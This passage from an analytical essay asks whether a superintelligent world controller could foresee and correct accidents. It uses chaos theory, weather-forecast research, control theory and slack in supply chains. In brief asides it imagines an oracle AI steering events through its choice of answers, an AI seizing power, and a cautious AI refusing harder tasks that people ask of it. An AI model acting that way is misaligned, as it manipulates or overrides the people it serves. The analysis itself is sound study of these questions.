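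Perrow's theory may also be useful just for describing systems. His lists direct attention to shared components, misleading instruments and processes that can't wait, all of which were present at Three Mile Island. Used this way, the theory makes no prediction about a world controller. Engineers would have to work out which constraints a particular design must enforce and how it could fail to enforce them, and no such design exists yet.

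## How far ahead any intelligence could predict

A superintelligent controller could remove the surprises behind normal accidents by learning more, unless some interactions would surprise any mind, in which case part of the risk would remain. Chaos is the best-understood limit on prediction, but a forecaster may also have too many combinations to check, lack data or the right concepts, or change the future by forecasting it.

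### Chaos and the predictability horizon

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Two copies that start almost identically soon behave quite differently, even if both follow the same exact laws. Let δ be the error in a forecaster's measurement of the starting state, and λ the rate at which errors grow. After a time t, the error is

δ × e^(λt)

The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Setting δ × e^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives

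T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

If Δ is as large as the system's ordinary fluctuations, T is the predictability horizon, the time after which a forecast is no better than a guess from long-run averages.

Better measurements help little because T grows only with the logarithm of their precision. Measuring a million times more precisely adds ln(1,000,000)/λ, or about 13.8/λ, to T. Errors double every ln(2)/λ, or about 0.69/λ, so the forecaster gains about 20 doubling times. That is 20 years if errors double every year, or 20 seconds if they double every second. Faster thinking doesn't increase T, since the formula already assumes perfect calculation.

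In a game of pinball, the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk, so an error the size of an atom grows to the size of a disk in 12 bounces (Heninger, 2023, *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*). At that rate, a player who knew the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre could predict three or four bounces. Measuring it a million times more precisely, to the width of an atom, would add fewer than nine bounces.

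### Superintelligence is not omniscience

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, apply this reasoning to a mind with unlimited computing power and memory that still has to obey the laws of physics. Such a mind could not measure anything perfectly, because heat makes atoms jostle at random and quantum mechanics limits how precisely anyone can know both where a particle is and how it is moving. Chaos can amplify these tiny uncertainties until they affect things people care about. Heninger and Johnson conclude that, at some skills, even the best possible mind could not do much better than people already do.

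Heninger and Johnson accept that a forecaster can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system even when it can't predict the details. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next year, but old records show roughly how many wet days to expect. A controller could therefore decide how much grain to store without knowing which harvests would fail. They name two exceptions. The statistics may change unpredictably, or the system may settle into one of several quite different patterns depending on how it started. Old records would also be a poor guide if the controller kept changing the world.

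Critics on the forum LessWrong mostly accepted the physics but thought it mattered less than Heninger and Johnson suggested. One pointed out that an AI able to imitate ten trillion unusually clever people, each thinking a hundred times faster than normal, would be far more capable than humans even though it still couldn't forecast the weather a year ahead. Another wrote that people deal with weather partly by preparing for whatever comes, and that good pinball players keep the ball in places where they can control it. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that arguments from chaos tend to prove too much, because they would also apply to humans, who plan successfully in a chaotic world.

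Some commenters also thought chaos could help a controller, because a tiny push in the right direction can have a large effect. But the controller would have to know the system very precisely and keep intervening, since a chaotic system drifts off course once the pushes stop.

The critics are right that chaos doesn't stop an AI from being vastly more capable than people, but it doesn't follow that such an AI would never have a catastrophic accident. It can't always avoid depending on chaotic systems. It could move a chemical plant out of the usual path of storms, but it would have to move farming indoors to grow the world's food without depending on the weather.

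### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather is a good test of these ideas because forecasters can check their predictions every day. Meteorologists have long thought that detailed forecasts can't reach much beyond two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this limit to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days.

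In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a deeper reason for a limit, that small errors grow faster than large ones. Tiny errors scramble the pattern of clouds within about 6 to 12 hours, then spread and eventually change weather systems thousands of kilometres across. The horizon formula assumes a single growth rate, so it overestimates how far ahead weather can be predicted. Suppose the first tenfold improvement in measurement added four days to the forecast, and each further one added half as much as the one before. The total gain would be 4 + 2 + 1 + … days, which never exceeds eight, however precise the measurements.

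Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested this with a conventional weather model, which calculates the weather from physical equations. They started five runs from states that differed by only a thousandth of today's measurement uncertainty. In the most detailed version of the model, their measure of the spread between the runs grew about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours. They then ran coarser versions for 45 days with ten different sizes of starting error. Reducing the starting error extended the useful forecast by less and less, until it levelled off at 12 to 13 days. The exact limit depends on how much error makes a forecast useless.

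They repeated the experiment with six AI models, which learn from records of past weather, and none reproduced this behaviour properly. Results from Pangu-Weather and Aurora implied that better measurements could extend forecasts without limit. GraphCast showed a limit of 15 to 17 days, but only because of numerical noise in the calculation. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI models that produce a range of possible forecasts, and these also reproduced the fast early growth of small errors poorly.

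Vonich and Hakim think the two-week limit may be wrong. They had GraphCast forecast from 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020. Then they compared each forecast with what had happened, changed the starting state slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The changes were about as large as typical errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state. At ten days, the adjusted forecasts had 86 percent less error than the originals on average, and at least 77 percent less in every case. In 61 cases that they adjusted over 32 days, forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns stayed useful for 27.5 days and detectably better than the originals for 33.

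Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method requires data on the weather being forecast. Vonich and Hakim claim only that starting states exist from which a model can follow the real atmosphere for a month. They argue that no such states should exist if small errors made large weather patterns unpredictable after two weeks. However, when they gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, its error fell by only 21 percent at day four, compared with 62 percent for GraphCast. Many of the adjustments must therefore have compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

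Their later work weakens the argument further. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) adjusted the model instead of the starting state. For 36 starting dates in 2017, this reduced GraphCast's error over ten days by 76 percent, almost as much as adjusting the starting state did (79 percent). Adjusting the model separately for each day of the forecast reduced the error by 87 percent. Because there are so many ways to fit the same weather, some of the improvement may be overfitting, meaning that the adjustments reproduce one particular month without correcting a real error. Vonich and Hakim now say they are less sure that their 30-day result shows a longer limit.

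Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, explain why AI models can forecast well while getting error growth wrong. Their training data leave out small, fast processes, so the models learn how these processes affect large weather patterns on average but not how quickly they magnify errors. Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this on a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. An AI model trained on all of them showed fast error growth similar to the butterfly effect, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of a model trained on less complete data. Pangu-Weather behaved similarly. The version that forecasts in 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that uses one-hour steps gave them for only two.

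A forecaster may predict large patterns better by ignoring details. This could help a controller plan for a drought, but would help less with accidents that begin with a detail, such as a maintenance tag covering a warning light.

The evidence still favours a limit of roughly two weeks on weather forecasting, though it comes mainly from models whose errors could affect that estimate. Whether the limit is two weeks or four matters little for a world controller. Either is long enough to move food and repair crews before a storm, but far too short to plan the next decade around particular storms.

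### Too many combinations

Chaos limits what a forecaster can know even with unlimited computing power. A real controller would also run out of time to calculate. For example, it would need 44,000 years to check every set of six among 10,000 parts. For many other planning problems, the computing time grows even faster with size.

The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, replies that such figures usually describe the hardest version of a problem, in which someone wants an exact answer to every possible case. For example, the known exact methods for finding the shortest route through a list of cities become impractically slow in the worst case, yet researchers have found the shortest route for a list of 85,900 cities. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, they have found a route at most 0.05 percent longer than the shortest possible. AI systems can also specialise in the cases that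 occur in practice, accept a small chance of error, or use more computers. Gwern concludes that complexity theory shows at most that neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent.

This reply is convincing for routes, where a nearly perfect answer is nearly as good as a perfect one. It is less convincing for safety, because one missed combination can cause a disaster. If a system had 167 dangerous triples and the controller found 99 percent of them, one or two would remain. Good average performance is also less reassuring here, because the controller would fix the dangers it found and leave those its methods were bad at finding.

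Gwern's best suggestion may be to change the problem, as warehouse owners do when they paint lines on the floor so that robots don't need to see as well as people. A controller could likewise make the world easier to check by splitting the 10,000 parts into 100 separate systems of 100 parts. At a billion sets a second, it could then check every set of six parts within each system in about two minutes in total. The systems would have to be truly separate, since this check would miss any interaction between them.

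Quanta Magazine (2025) describes a limit called undecidability, which physicists have found in collections of quantum particles and in flowing liquids. Even someone who knew the exact state of such a system could not work out everything about its future. But undecidability only means that no single method can answer every question of a certain kind. It doesn't prevent a controller from showing that a particular reactor will stay cool for the next month. The controller could also avoid designs it couldn't analyse.

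### Missing data and wrong concepts

A controller can't calculate facts that its data don't contain. Hassanzadeh and colleagues make this point about weather models. Designers of these models have concentrated on better architectures and training methods, but neither can replace information missing from the training data.

Sometimes the data fit two explanations equally well. Vonich and Hakim could reduce the same forecast errors by correcting either the starting state or the model, and more computing would not have shown which was wrong. They made some progress by using a second model as a check, accepting a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. Under this rule, changes to the starting state alone reduced GraphCast's error by 31 percent instead of 79, while the benefit to Pangu-Weather rose from 14 percent to 21. But the check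 could still have missed a fault that both models shared, and copies of one controller would share many faults.

Wrong concepts are harder to notice than missing data. The operators at Three Mile Island believed that a high water level in the pressurizer meant the cooling circuit was full. A more precise gauge would only have made them more confident. A superintelligence would probably not have made that mistake, since physicists already understood boiling water. It might still make similar mistakes where nobody has the right concepts yet, such as in predicting how a new crop would affect soil organisms that no one has studied.

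New sensors and experiments can fill many of these gaps, but some gaps take a long time to fill. If a farming method damages soil only after twenty years, and nobody knows how, a trial may have to run for most of that time. Events that have never happened before are also hard to predict. AI weather models tend to miss unprecedented extremes, although Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite evidence that the models can learn from similar events in other regions. A controller could learn about regional accidents in this way, but not about global ones, because it would have no other world to learn from.

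Supposed limits of this kind can be wrong, however. Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention an old estimate that forecasting the weather from past data alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records. Today's AI models do it with about forty years of records, because they learn general patterns instead of searching for a past day that matches the present one. A superintelligence might prove other estimates wrong too.

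### Forecasts that change the future

Weather doesn't react to forecasts, but people do. Suppose 5 percent of households would find no grain in the shops if nobody published a forecast, and that every percentage point of forecast shortage causes enough hoarding to add half a point. If the controller announced 5 percent, the shortage would be 7.5 percent. A correct forecast x would have to satisfy

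x = 5 + 0.5x

which gives 10 percent. The controller could therefore make a perfectly accurate forecast that caused half of the shortage. If each forecast point added 1.2 points instead, the only forecast that could come true would be that every household went without.

An AI that only answers questions, which AI researchers call an oracle, would have this problem too. One of Heninger and Johnson's critics noted that an oracle could influence events by choosing its answers. Another replied that an AI doing this deliberately would no longer be an oracle, and that people should ask a trustworthy one for plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. In the grain example, the controller might send extra supplies to the shops before mentioning a shortage.

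Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable too. AI Impacts, the research group that published their investigation, adds that people might still be controllable even if nobody could predict them. A controller could make its forecasts more accurate by restricting what people do, but they would be less free.

Successful prevention also makes forecasts hard to check. If the controller predicts a blackout and prevents it, nobody can tell whether the blackout would otherwise have happened, or whether the controller is preventing hundreds of disasters a year or reacting to hundreds of false alarms. For minor faults, it could ignore a random sample of its warnings and count how many came true, but it couldn't responsibly do this for a famine.

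### Knowing which states are dangerous

People can remove a hazard they know about without predicting what would trigger an accident. No one could have foreseen the minute at which the relief valve at Three Mile Island would stick. But an operator who knew that both emergency feedwater lines were closed would have recognized the danger and could have reopened them two days before the accident.

A commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* wrote that control usually means avoiding trouble, because sensible people stay out of situations that only a genius could handle. Gwern quotes a similar idea from the mathematician John von Neumann, as paraphrased by the physicist Freeman Dyson: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." Chaos limits forecasts of when a storm will strike or a valve will stick. It is a much weaker objection to this kind of foresight, because a controller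 can recognise that a plant couldn't survive either event without knowing when it will happen.

An AI controlling a large plant would have to tell dangerous states from harmless ones, because some fault is nearly always present. If a plant had 100 safeguards, and each was out of order 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, at least one would be out of order 63 percent of the time and at least two 26 percent of the time. If the AI shut the plant down whenever two or more safeguards were out of order, the plant would lose about a quarter of its output. To avoid these shutdowns safely, the AI would have to know which pairs of faults were dangerous, including those that no designer had recognised.

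So knowing about dangerous states gets around the limit from chaos, but not the limits from too many combinations, missing data and wrong concepts. A superintelligence could greatly reduce those three limits. They seem to have mattered far more than chaos at Three Mile Island, which suggests that many of the surprises Perrow described would not have surprised a superintelligence.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

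Researchers could test this with AI systems of increasing ability. Each system would receive the same data about many working plants and write a sealed list of combinations it considered dangerous. Over the following years, investigators would compare the lists with the accidents and near misses that occurred. They would have to limit the lists' length, because an AI that listed every combination would never miss an accident.

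If the share of unlisted accidents fell towards zero as the AI systems improved, that would be good evidence that only limited minds fail to expect the interactions behind them. If it levelled off well above zero, Perrow's supporters would have evidence that some accidents can't be predicted, however capable the system. The researchers could then add sensors to some of the plants to find out whether the AI systems had reached a real limit or lacked data.

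Some accidents may be easier to foresee than others. *Hierarchy of extreme-event predictability in turbulence revealed by machine learning* (2026) found that some extreme events in a turbulent flow could be predicted much further ahead than others. Filtering out small structures in the flow did not change how far ahead the events could be predicted, but filtering out larger ones did. If industrial accidents were similar, a controller might get most of its warning from a few large features, such as how much spare capacity a power grid had left.

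The dispute about weather would be easier to settle. Someone would have to make useful, detailed forecasts in real time, well over two weeks ahead, for several seasons.

Global catastrophes are too rare to test an AI controller's foresight by its record of avoiding them. If the yearly risk is p, the chance of n years without a catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when n is about 3/p. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the risk was below one in ten million a year would therefore take about 30 million years without a catastrophe. People would have to judge the controller's foresight much earlier, from how well it predicted smaller accidents and whether they could follow its reasoning about larger ones.

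## Correcting errors after they appear

A controller that can't foresee every failure may still notice one early and repair the damage. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the setting and turns on the heating when the room is too cold, so it can respond to an open window without having predicted it. Engineers call this feedback. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and each step can fail. Sensors may report too late or too coarsely, the decision-maker may hesitate or follow a rigid rule, and the intervention may come at the wrong time or place.

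This kind of feedback deals with problems within minutes or weeks. Over years, a controller also has to learn which of its methods were wrong, and it can learn from only one world.

### Delay

Feedback can easily correct a disturbance that would fade anyway, but it is harder to correct one that reinforces itself, as hoarding and epidemics do. Suppose a shortage doubles every hour, and the controller needs three hours to detect it, choose a response and deliver supplies. Whoever is in charge, the shortage will be eight times as large by the time the supplies arrive.

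A superintelligence could shorten the delay, but perhaps not by much. If a shortage doubled every hour, detection took one hour, and delivery took two, the shortage would grow eightfold under a controller that decided instantly and sixteenfold under a human committee that needed an hour to decide. To shorten the delay further, the controller would need to use faster sensors or store supplies closer to the people who need them.

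This growth matters because every controller has limited means. Suppose the shortage doubles each hour, and at the end of each hour trucks can deliver at most 100 tonnes. A shortage of 90 tonnes falls to 80, then 60, then 20, and is gone an hour later. A shortage of 110 tonnes rises to 120, 140 and 180, and the trucks never catch up. With a three-hour delay, the controller can recover from an initial shortage of 12 tonnes, which grows to 96 in that time, but not from one of 13, which grows to 104.

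In *Respect the Unstable*, the control engineer Stein (2003) makes the same point about machines. A controller of limited strength can stabilise an unstable system only if disturbances are small enough. In 1989 a prototype of the Gripen, an unstable Swedish fighter, crashed while landing. Early press reports suggested that the control hardware had worked properly, but that the control program became unstable when the aircraft's control surfaces could not move fast enough.

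Delay also magnifies errors of measurement. Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, analyse a person balancing a stick upright on one hand. About 0.3 seconds pass between a movement of the stick and the hand's response. If deviations grow at rate p and the delay is τ, there is some frequency at which errors in what the person sees grow by a factor of at least

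e^(pτ)

Skill cannot lower this minimum. For a stick with all its weight at the top, the minimum is about 2.6 if the stick is a metre long and 6.5 if it is 25 centimetres long, because shorter sticks fall faster. For a shortage that doubles every hour, with a three-hour delay, the minimum is again eight.

Where the person looks also matters. Someone who watches the middle of the metre-long stick instead of its top has a minimum of about 15, because the middle can seem still while the stick is moving. The operators at Three Mile Island had a similar problem when they watched the water level in the pressurizer while the core was losing its coolant.

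### How much information control requires

Suppose an error multiplies by a in every time step, random disturbances add to it, and the controller then subtracts a correction. According to the data-rate theorem, the controller can keep the error from growing without limit only if the information it receives per step, R, satisfies

R > log₂ a

R is measured in bits, each the answer to one yes-or-no question. Each step multiplies the range in which the error might lie by a, and the controller can halve that range with each bit it receives. If errors double every hour, one bit an hour only just offsets the growth and leaves no capacity to correct new disturbances.

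*Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) proved that one bit per step is enough whenever *a* is at least 1 but below 2. Most of the bits in the scheme indicate only whether the error is positive or negative, but occasionally one indicates whether the error is still within the expected range. If it isn't, the controller stops correcting and searches larger and larger ranges until it finds the error again.

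A controller that receives the minimum information may still control poorly. If each new disturbance is at most 1 unit, the smallest limit on the error that a one-bit controller can guarantee is 1/(1 − a/2), which is 4 units when a is 1.5 and 20 units when a is 1.9. If disturbances can be any size, Kostina and colleagues prove only that the error stays bounded on average, so an enormous error, such as a famine, remains possible.

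The required flow of information is probably not the main obstacle for a world controller. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains that when a system can go wrong in several independent directions, the minimum information rates needed to control each one add up. A million quantities that each doubled every hour would require a little over a million bits an hour, or about 280 a second, far less than a phone call uses. But the information has to be about the right quantities. For example, video from every street would not help against a crop fungus that nobody was measuring.

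### Why suppressing some disturbances amplifies others

Suppose a region's grain supply swings from shortage to glut and back every six weeks, and shipments take three weeks to arrive. Grain that the controller sends at the height of the shortage arrives at the height of the glut and makes the swing larger. The same policy would work well against a shortage that lasted a year. Feedback can therefore reduce slow disturbances and worsen faster ones.

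Bode's sensitivity integral, named after the engineer Hendrik Bode, gives a precise version of this trade-off. Let S(ω) be the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance of frequency ω. A value below 1 means that feedback helps, and a value above 1 means that it does harm. Then

∫₀^∞ ln |S(ω)| dω = π × (the sum of the system's unstable growth rates)

For a stable system the right-hand side is zero, so a controller that reduces disturbances at some frequencies must amplify them at others by the same total amount, measured on a logarithmic scale. If it halves disturbances over one range of frequencies, it must double them over another range of the same width, or increase them by 7 percent over a range ten times as wide. For an unstable system, the total amplification must exceed the total reduction.

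Stein compares control designers to ditch diggers, who can move dirt around but never get rid of it. Designers can likewise move amplification between frequencies but can't eliminate it. Spreading it thinly over very high frequencies would require equipment that responds precisely to very fast signals. Real equipment stops doing so above some frequency, so the amplification has to fit below it.

Stein's main example is the X-29, an experimental American aircraft with forward-swept wings. Its designers accepted instability because it made the aircraft more efficient at supersonic speed. At lower speeds, a deviation in pitch could double in about 0.12 seconds, too fast for a pilot to manage alone for long. Because the fuselage flexed and the computers took only 80 samples a second, he calculated that any controller with the performance the designers wanted would amplify some disturbances by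 at least 75 percent. Several teams failed to meet the usual military safety margins, and the aircraft flew only because it received a special exemption. Better designers could have discovered the problem sooner, but they would have had to change the aircraft to solve it.

Such an aircraft also can't fly without its controller. The X-29 had three digital control channels so that two could outvote a faulty one. But an undiscovered design error could affect all three, so the designers added three analogue backups with different control rules. A world controller that made the power supply more efficient but unstable would need similar backups, because nobody could switch the controller off for repairs.

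Foresight can relax Bode's limit. Martins, Dahleh and Doyle (2007) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Disturbance Attenuation in the Presence of Side Information* that warning a controller of disturbances before they arrive lowers the minimum total amplification by at most the capacity of the channel that carries the warnings. For example, if disturbances double every hour, warnings that carry one bit an hour can at most cancel the extra amplification due to instability. With unlimited warnings, the controller could cancel the disturbances completely.

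This result applies to any controller that can't use information from the future, however complicated its program is. A controller that forecasts storms well has a real advantage. Forecasting helps less with a normal accident, because the accident starts with an interaction inside the system that nobody expects, so there may be no warning.

### Having enough responses

The British cyberneticist Ross Ashby formulated a third limit, the law of requisite variety. Suppose a region can suffer 12 kinds of breakdown, and no response produces the same outcome for any two of them. A controller with four responses will then face at least 12/4 = 3 different outcomes, however it matches responses to breakdowns. To get the same good outcome every time, it needs 12 responses. *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (2015) points out that a controller that always responds the same way removes no variety. *Core and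 Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence* (2022) quotes Ashby's statement that a regulator's capacity "cannot exceed its capacity as a channel for variety".

The answer depends heavily on how one counts disturbances. *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) calls the counting method the key assumption in applying the law to the real world. If drought, blight and flood all require the same delivery of grain, they count as one disturbance. A controller may not need to respond to small disturbances at all. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) notes that systems can deflect fine-scale impacts without a specific response to each, as a roof keeps out rain without reacting to every drop. Buffers work this way, so a controller needs less variety in a world with good buffers.

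Chin and colleagues interpret requisite variety broadly, to include a controller's physical power to intervene, how often it can intervene, and whether its decisions use all of that power. A superintelligence might think of many ways to repair a power station, but it could use only those for which it had parts and machines.

### What carries over to an economy

The data-rate theorem and Bode's integral do not apply directly to an economy, because in their basic forms they assume a linear system, in which large disturbances grow at the same rate as small ones and the growth rates stay constant. In an economy, a small shortage may shrink as prices rise and people buy less, while a large one sets off hoarding. An epidemic slows down as more people become immune. In a linear system, the same theory covers holding the system near one point, keeping it within a region and bringing it back from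 anywhere. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* treats these as fundamentally different problems for nonlinear systems. The formulas are therefore less reliable for catastrophes than for small departures from normal operation.

The physical reasons behind the formulas do carry over. Ships take time to cross an ocean in an economy too, and a late correction can make matters worse. A superintelligence would relax some of the limits more than others:

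| Limit | What superior intelligence improves | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Time spent deciding | Time for signals to arrive and for crews, ships and machines to act |
| Data-rate theorem | How much the controller infers from each measurement | The need for some measurement of everything that can run out of control |
| Bode's integral | Warnings, and the choice of which disturbances to amplify | The trade-off itself, for disturbances that come without warning |
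| Requisite variety | The number of responses the controller can think of | The number its equipment can carry out |

All these limits apply to a system as it stands. Given enough time, a superintelligence could build faster sensors, move supplies closer to cities, or separate the parts a disturbance spreads through so that it grows more slowly. These changes would probably help more than quick thinking during an emergency. But the superintelligence would have to know beforehand which systems needed them, and in some cases the need would become obvious only after something had gone wrong.

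### Whether skill requires failure

Some people argue that a superintelligence would go on making mistakes however much it knew. On this view, skill comes from trying things and failing. Books can reduce the number of failures a learner needs, but only because earlier people tried things and wrote down what happened, and no such record exists for a radically new task. There is always a harder task, so a mind that has mastered everything people can do will move on to things at which it is a beginner. Its mistakes would then involve technology that people don't understand, so people could not recognise an error in time to stop it. People who make this argument consider it a reason to fear superintelligence more, since an AI that intended no harm might still kill everyone by accident.

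One reply is that occasional mistakes don't matter much. Humans make mistakes, as Andrew Wiles did in his first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but mistakes of that kind don't help chimpanzees in a conflict with humans. Another reply is that people underestimate how much can be done with existing knowledge. Records of past experiments may already contain enough information to do many things nobody has done, if a mind could put it all together. A superintelligence might also do the equivalent of a thousand years of thinking and then try a hundred plans at once, needing only one to work.

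That last reply applies to an AI trying to achieve a single goal, such as inventing a new material or seizing power. A world controller, however, must avoid causing a catastrophe in all of its hundred attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of causing one, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 63 percent. The comparison with chimpanzees has the same weakness. Humans easily defeat chimpanzees but have still had reactor accidents and financial crises.

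The claim that failure is necessary also seems too strong. The first attempt to land a probe on Saturn's moon Titan, with Huygens, succeeded because the engineers knew the physics and had tested the parts. They had learned from many failures, but those were smaller and happened elsewhere. So a superintelligence might need far fewer failures than people do, and could choose where most of them happened.

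Much would depend on how often the controller tried new things. It could refuse the harder tasks and keep to familiar methods. An AI that knew it might fail badly could become very cautious, even when people asked it to do more. But the climate, diseases and people's wishes would keep changing, so it could not avoid new tasks entirely.

### One world is a poor teacher

Doctors test a drug by giving it to some patients and not others, then comparing the results. A controller that introduces the same policy everywhere, like the soil management method in the earlier example, has no untreated group for comparison. If famine deaths fall over the next ten years, the cause could be the policy or good weather.

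The controller learns even less about catastrophes that haven't happened. After n years without one, it can be 95 percent confident only that the yearly risk is below about 3/n. That upper bound is about 3 percent after a century and 1 percent after three centuries.

Even this bound assumes that the risk stayed the same. If the controller replaced most of the world's infrastructure every 30 years, only the latest 30 years would be evidence about the present system, and the bound would be 10 percent a year however long the full record was. Near misses provide more evidence, which is why high reliability organisations study them. But somebody has to recognise them, and it may be hard to tell how close one came to disaster.

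The evidence would build up faster with separate regions. If a hundred similar regions ran independently for ten years and none collapsed, the controller would have a thousand region-years of evidence and could put an upper limit of about 0.3 percent a year on each region's risk of collapse. The controller would still learn little about catastrophes that can happen only to the whole world at once.

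### Learning without a catastrophe

The controller could simulate as many worlds for comparison as its computers could run. It could test designs for a new irrigation system in a thousand simulated versions of a river basin, each with different weather, and reject the designs that failed. The results would be only as accurate as the model, so the controller would have to compare some simulated failures with real ones. To learn whether a simulated blackout was realistic, for example, it might have to disconnect a real region from the grid.

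Regional trials would provide real evidence. The controller could choose at random which regions adopted a new method and use the others for comparison. Common problems would soon show up, but rare ones would take much longer. To be 95 percent confident that a new method caused fewer than one disaster per region per century, the controller would need about 300 region-years without a disaster. If six of twelve regions used the method, that would take 50 years.

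A trial is also misleading if the regions are closely connected. When a crop fails in the trial region, neighbours may send food and suffer shortages themselves. The trial region then looks better than it should, and the comparison regions look worse. Some problems appear only when every region adopts a method. If one region sends its ships through the shortest canal, they arrive sooner, but if all twelve regions do, the canal may jam. Other changes, such as releasing particles into the atmosphere to cool the planet, would affect every region from the start.

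Staged changes, in which the controller extends a method from one region to the next, limit the damage from faults that the trial missed. But the pause between stages has to be longer than a fault takes to appear, and the controller may not know how long that is. Waiting can also do harm. If a new medicine would save 100,000 lives a year, an unnecessary pause of ten years would result in a million preventable deaths.

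Stopping a change doesn't reverse it, so each region would have to keep the old equipment, seed and skills until the new method was known to work. It would also have to be able to run the old version while its neighbours ran the new one. A system whose parts must all use the same version at once, such as a shared payment network, can't be changed in stages.

The controller could also cause small failures deliberately. It might switch off one pump in a plant to see whether the backup started, or two at once to look for dangerous combinations. A plant with 100 safeguards has 4,950 possible pairs, so testing one pair a day would take about 14 years. The controller could divide the tests among twelve identical plants and finish in a little over a year. Such tests would reveal interactions that the controller had left out of its simulations, but it would have to keep each failure within the plant.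 If the plants depended closely on one another, a small deliberate failure might become a large accident.

Each of these methods therefore needs regions that the controller can separate from the rest of the world, at least for a while. The regions must also be similar enough for a lesson from one to apply to another, but protection against common-mode failures works better when regions differ. The controller might keep two or three types of region, with several of each, so that it could compare regions within a type and no single flaw would affect every region.

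The controller itself would be the hardest part to isolate. A new version could run one region while the old version ran the others, and people could compare the results. But running a region under supervision is a different task from having the final say over the world, and people could not see how the new version handled that task until it was in charge of everything.

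## Whether better forecasts lead to more slack or less

Slack protects a controller against problems it has not foreseen and cannot correct quickly. Much of today's slack exists because people forecast badly. Shops keep spare stock because they don't know what customers will buy, and airlines keep crews on standby because they don't know who will fall ill. If a controller could forecast much better than people do, it could safely give up some of this slack. But it might also give up slack it would later need for something it had not forecast.

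### Information as a substitute for slack

In *Organization Design* (1974), the organisation theorist Jay Galbraith explained how uncertainty affects the form an organisation takes. An organisation that can't plan everything beforehand has to make decisions while the work is under way, and people can handle only so many at once. It can find ways to process more information, such as better computers or more direct contact between departments. Or it can reduce the number of decisions by making departments self-sufficient or by adding slack, such as extra time and stock. If every delivery has a two-week margin, nobody needs to reschedule the factory when a truck is three days late. A superintelligence could process far more information than any human organisation, so on Galbraith's theory it would need less slack.

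The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts formalised the trade-off in a 1988 article on communication and inventory. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) summarises their main result, which is that a firm's profits are convex in the share of its market that it supplies from stock. Combining production to order with production for stock is therefore never more profitable than the better of the two alone, so firms tend to specialise in one or the other.

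To see why, suppose a supplier has 100 similar customers whose orders vary independently, and the spare stock it needs is proportional to the square root of the number of orders it doesn't know in advance. With 100 unknown orders, it needs 10 pallets. If it phones 50 customers to ask what they will order, it needs about 7, a saving of 3. Phoning the other 50 saves the remaining 7. So if the first 50 calls are worth their cost, the next 50 are worth even more. A controller that began to replace spare stock with information would have a growing incentive to continue until none was left.

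Firms have moved in this direction for decades. Dudley and Lasserre (1986) noted in *Information As Substitute for Inventories* that North American manufacturers were keeping less stock relative to their sales. They proposed that firms were replacing stock with information as communication became cheaper, and Canadian data on inventories and telecommunications with Europe were consistent with this. *Subscription-Based Inventory Planning for E-Grocery Retailing* (2024) cites a proof that knowing orders in advance helps a retailer in the same way as faster deliveries.

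A controller could also make demand steadier instead of predicting it. *Intertemporal Demand Allocation for Inventory Control in Online Marketplaces* (2026) analyses a platform that decides which seller receives each order. By spreading orders differently over time, the platform changes how predictable each seller's demand is, and therefore how much stock the seller keeps.

The evidence on AI is mixed. UCLA Anderson Review's *Supply Chains Benefit When Manufacturers Adopt AI* (2025) summarises a working paper which found that when manufacturers adopted AI, their suppliers had fewer shortages and less excess stock, even if the suppliers didn't use AI themselves. But McElheran and colleagues found in US census data on manufacturing that AI use at first increased stocks of half-finished goods. They suggest that factories needed larger buffers while they reorganised production, and that some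 may have run backup production lines because they were unsure the AI was reliable. Their data predate today's AI systems. The two findings are compatible if firms add slack while they distrust a new system and remove that slack once they trust the system's forecasts.

### What the safety-stock formula leaves out

Businesses often calculate their spare stock, which they call safety stock, with the formula

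z × σ × √L

Here σ is the standard deviation of the daily forecast error, L is the number of days a new delivery takes to arrive, and z depends on how rarely the business wants to run out. The square root appears because independent errors partly cancel over several days. For a warehouse that wants enough stock in 99 percent of delivery periods, z is 2.33. With a daily error of 100 units and a nine-day delivery time, it needs

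2.33 × 100 × √9 ≈ 700 units

If its forecasts become ten times better, it needs only 70 and still runs out just as rarely, as long as forecast errors are the only problem.

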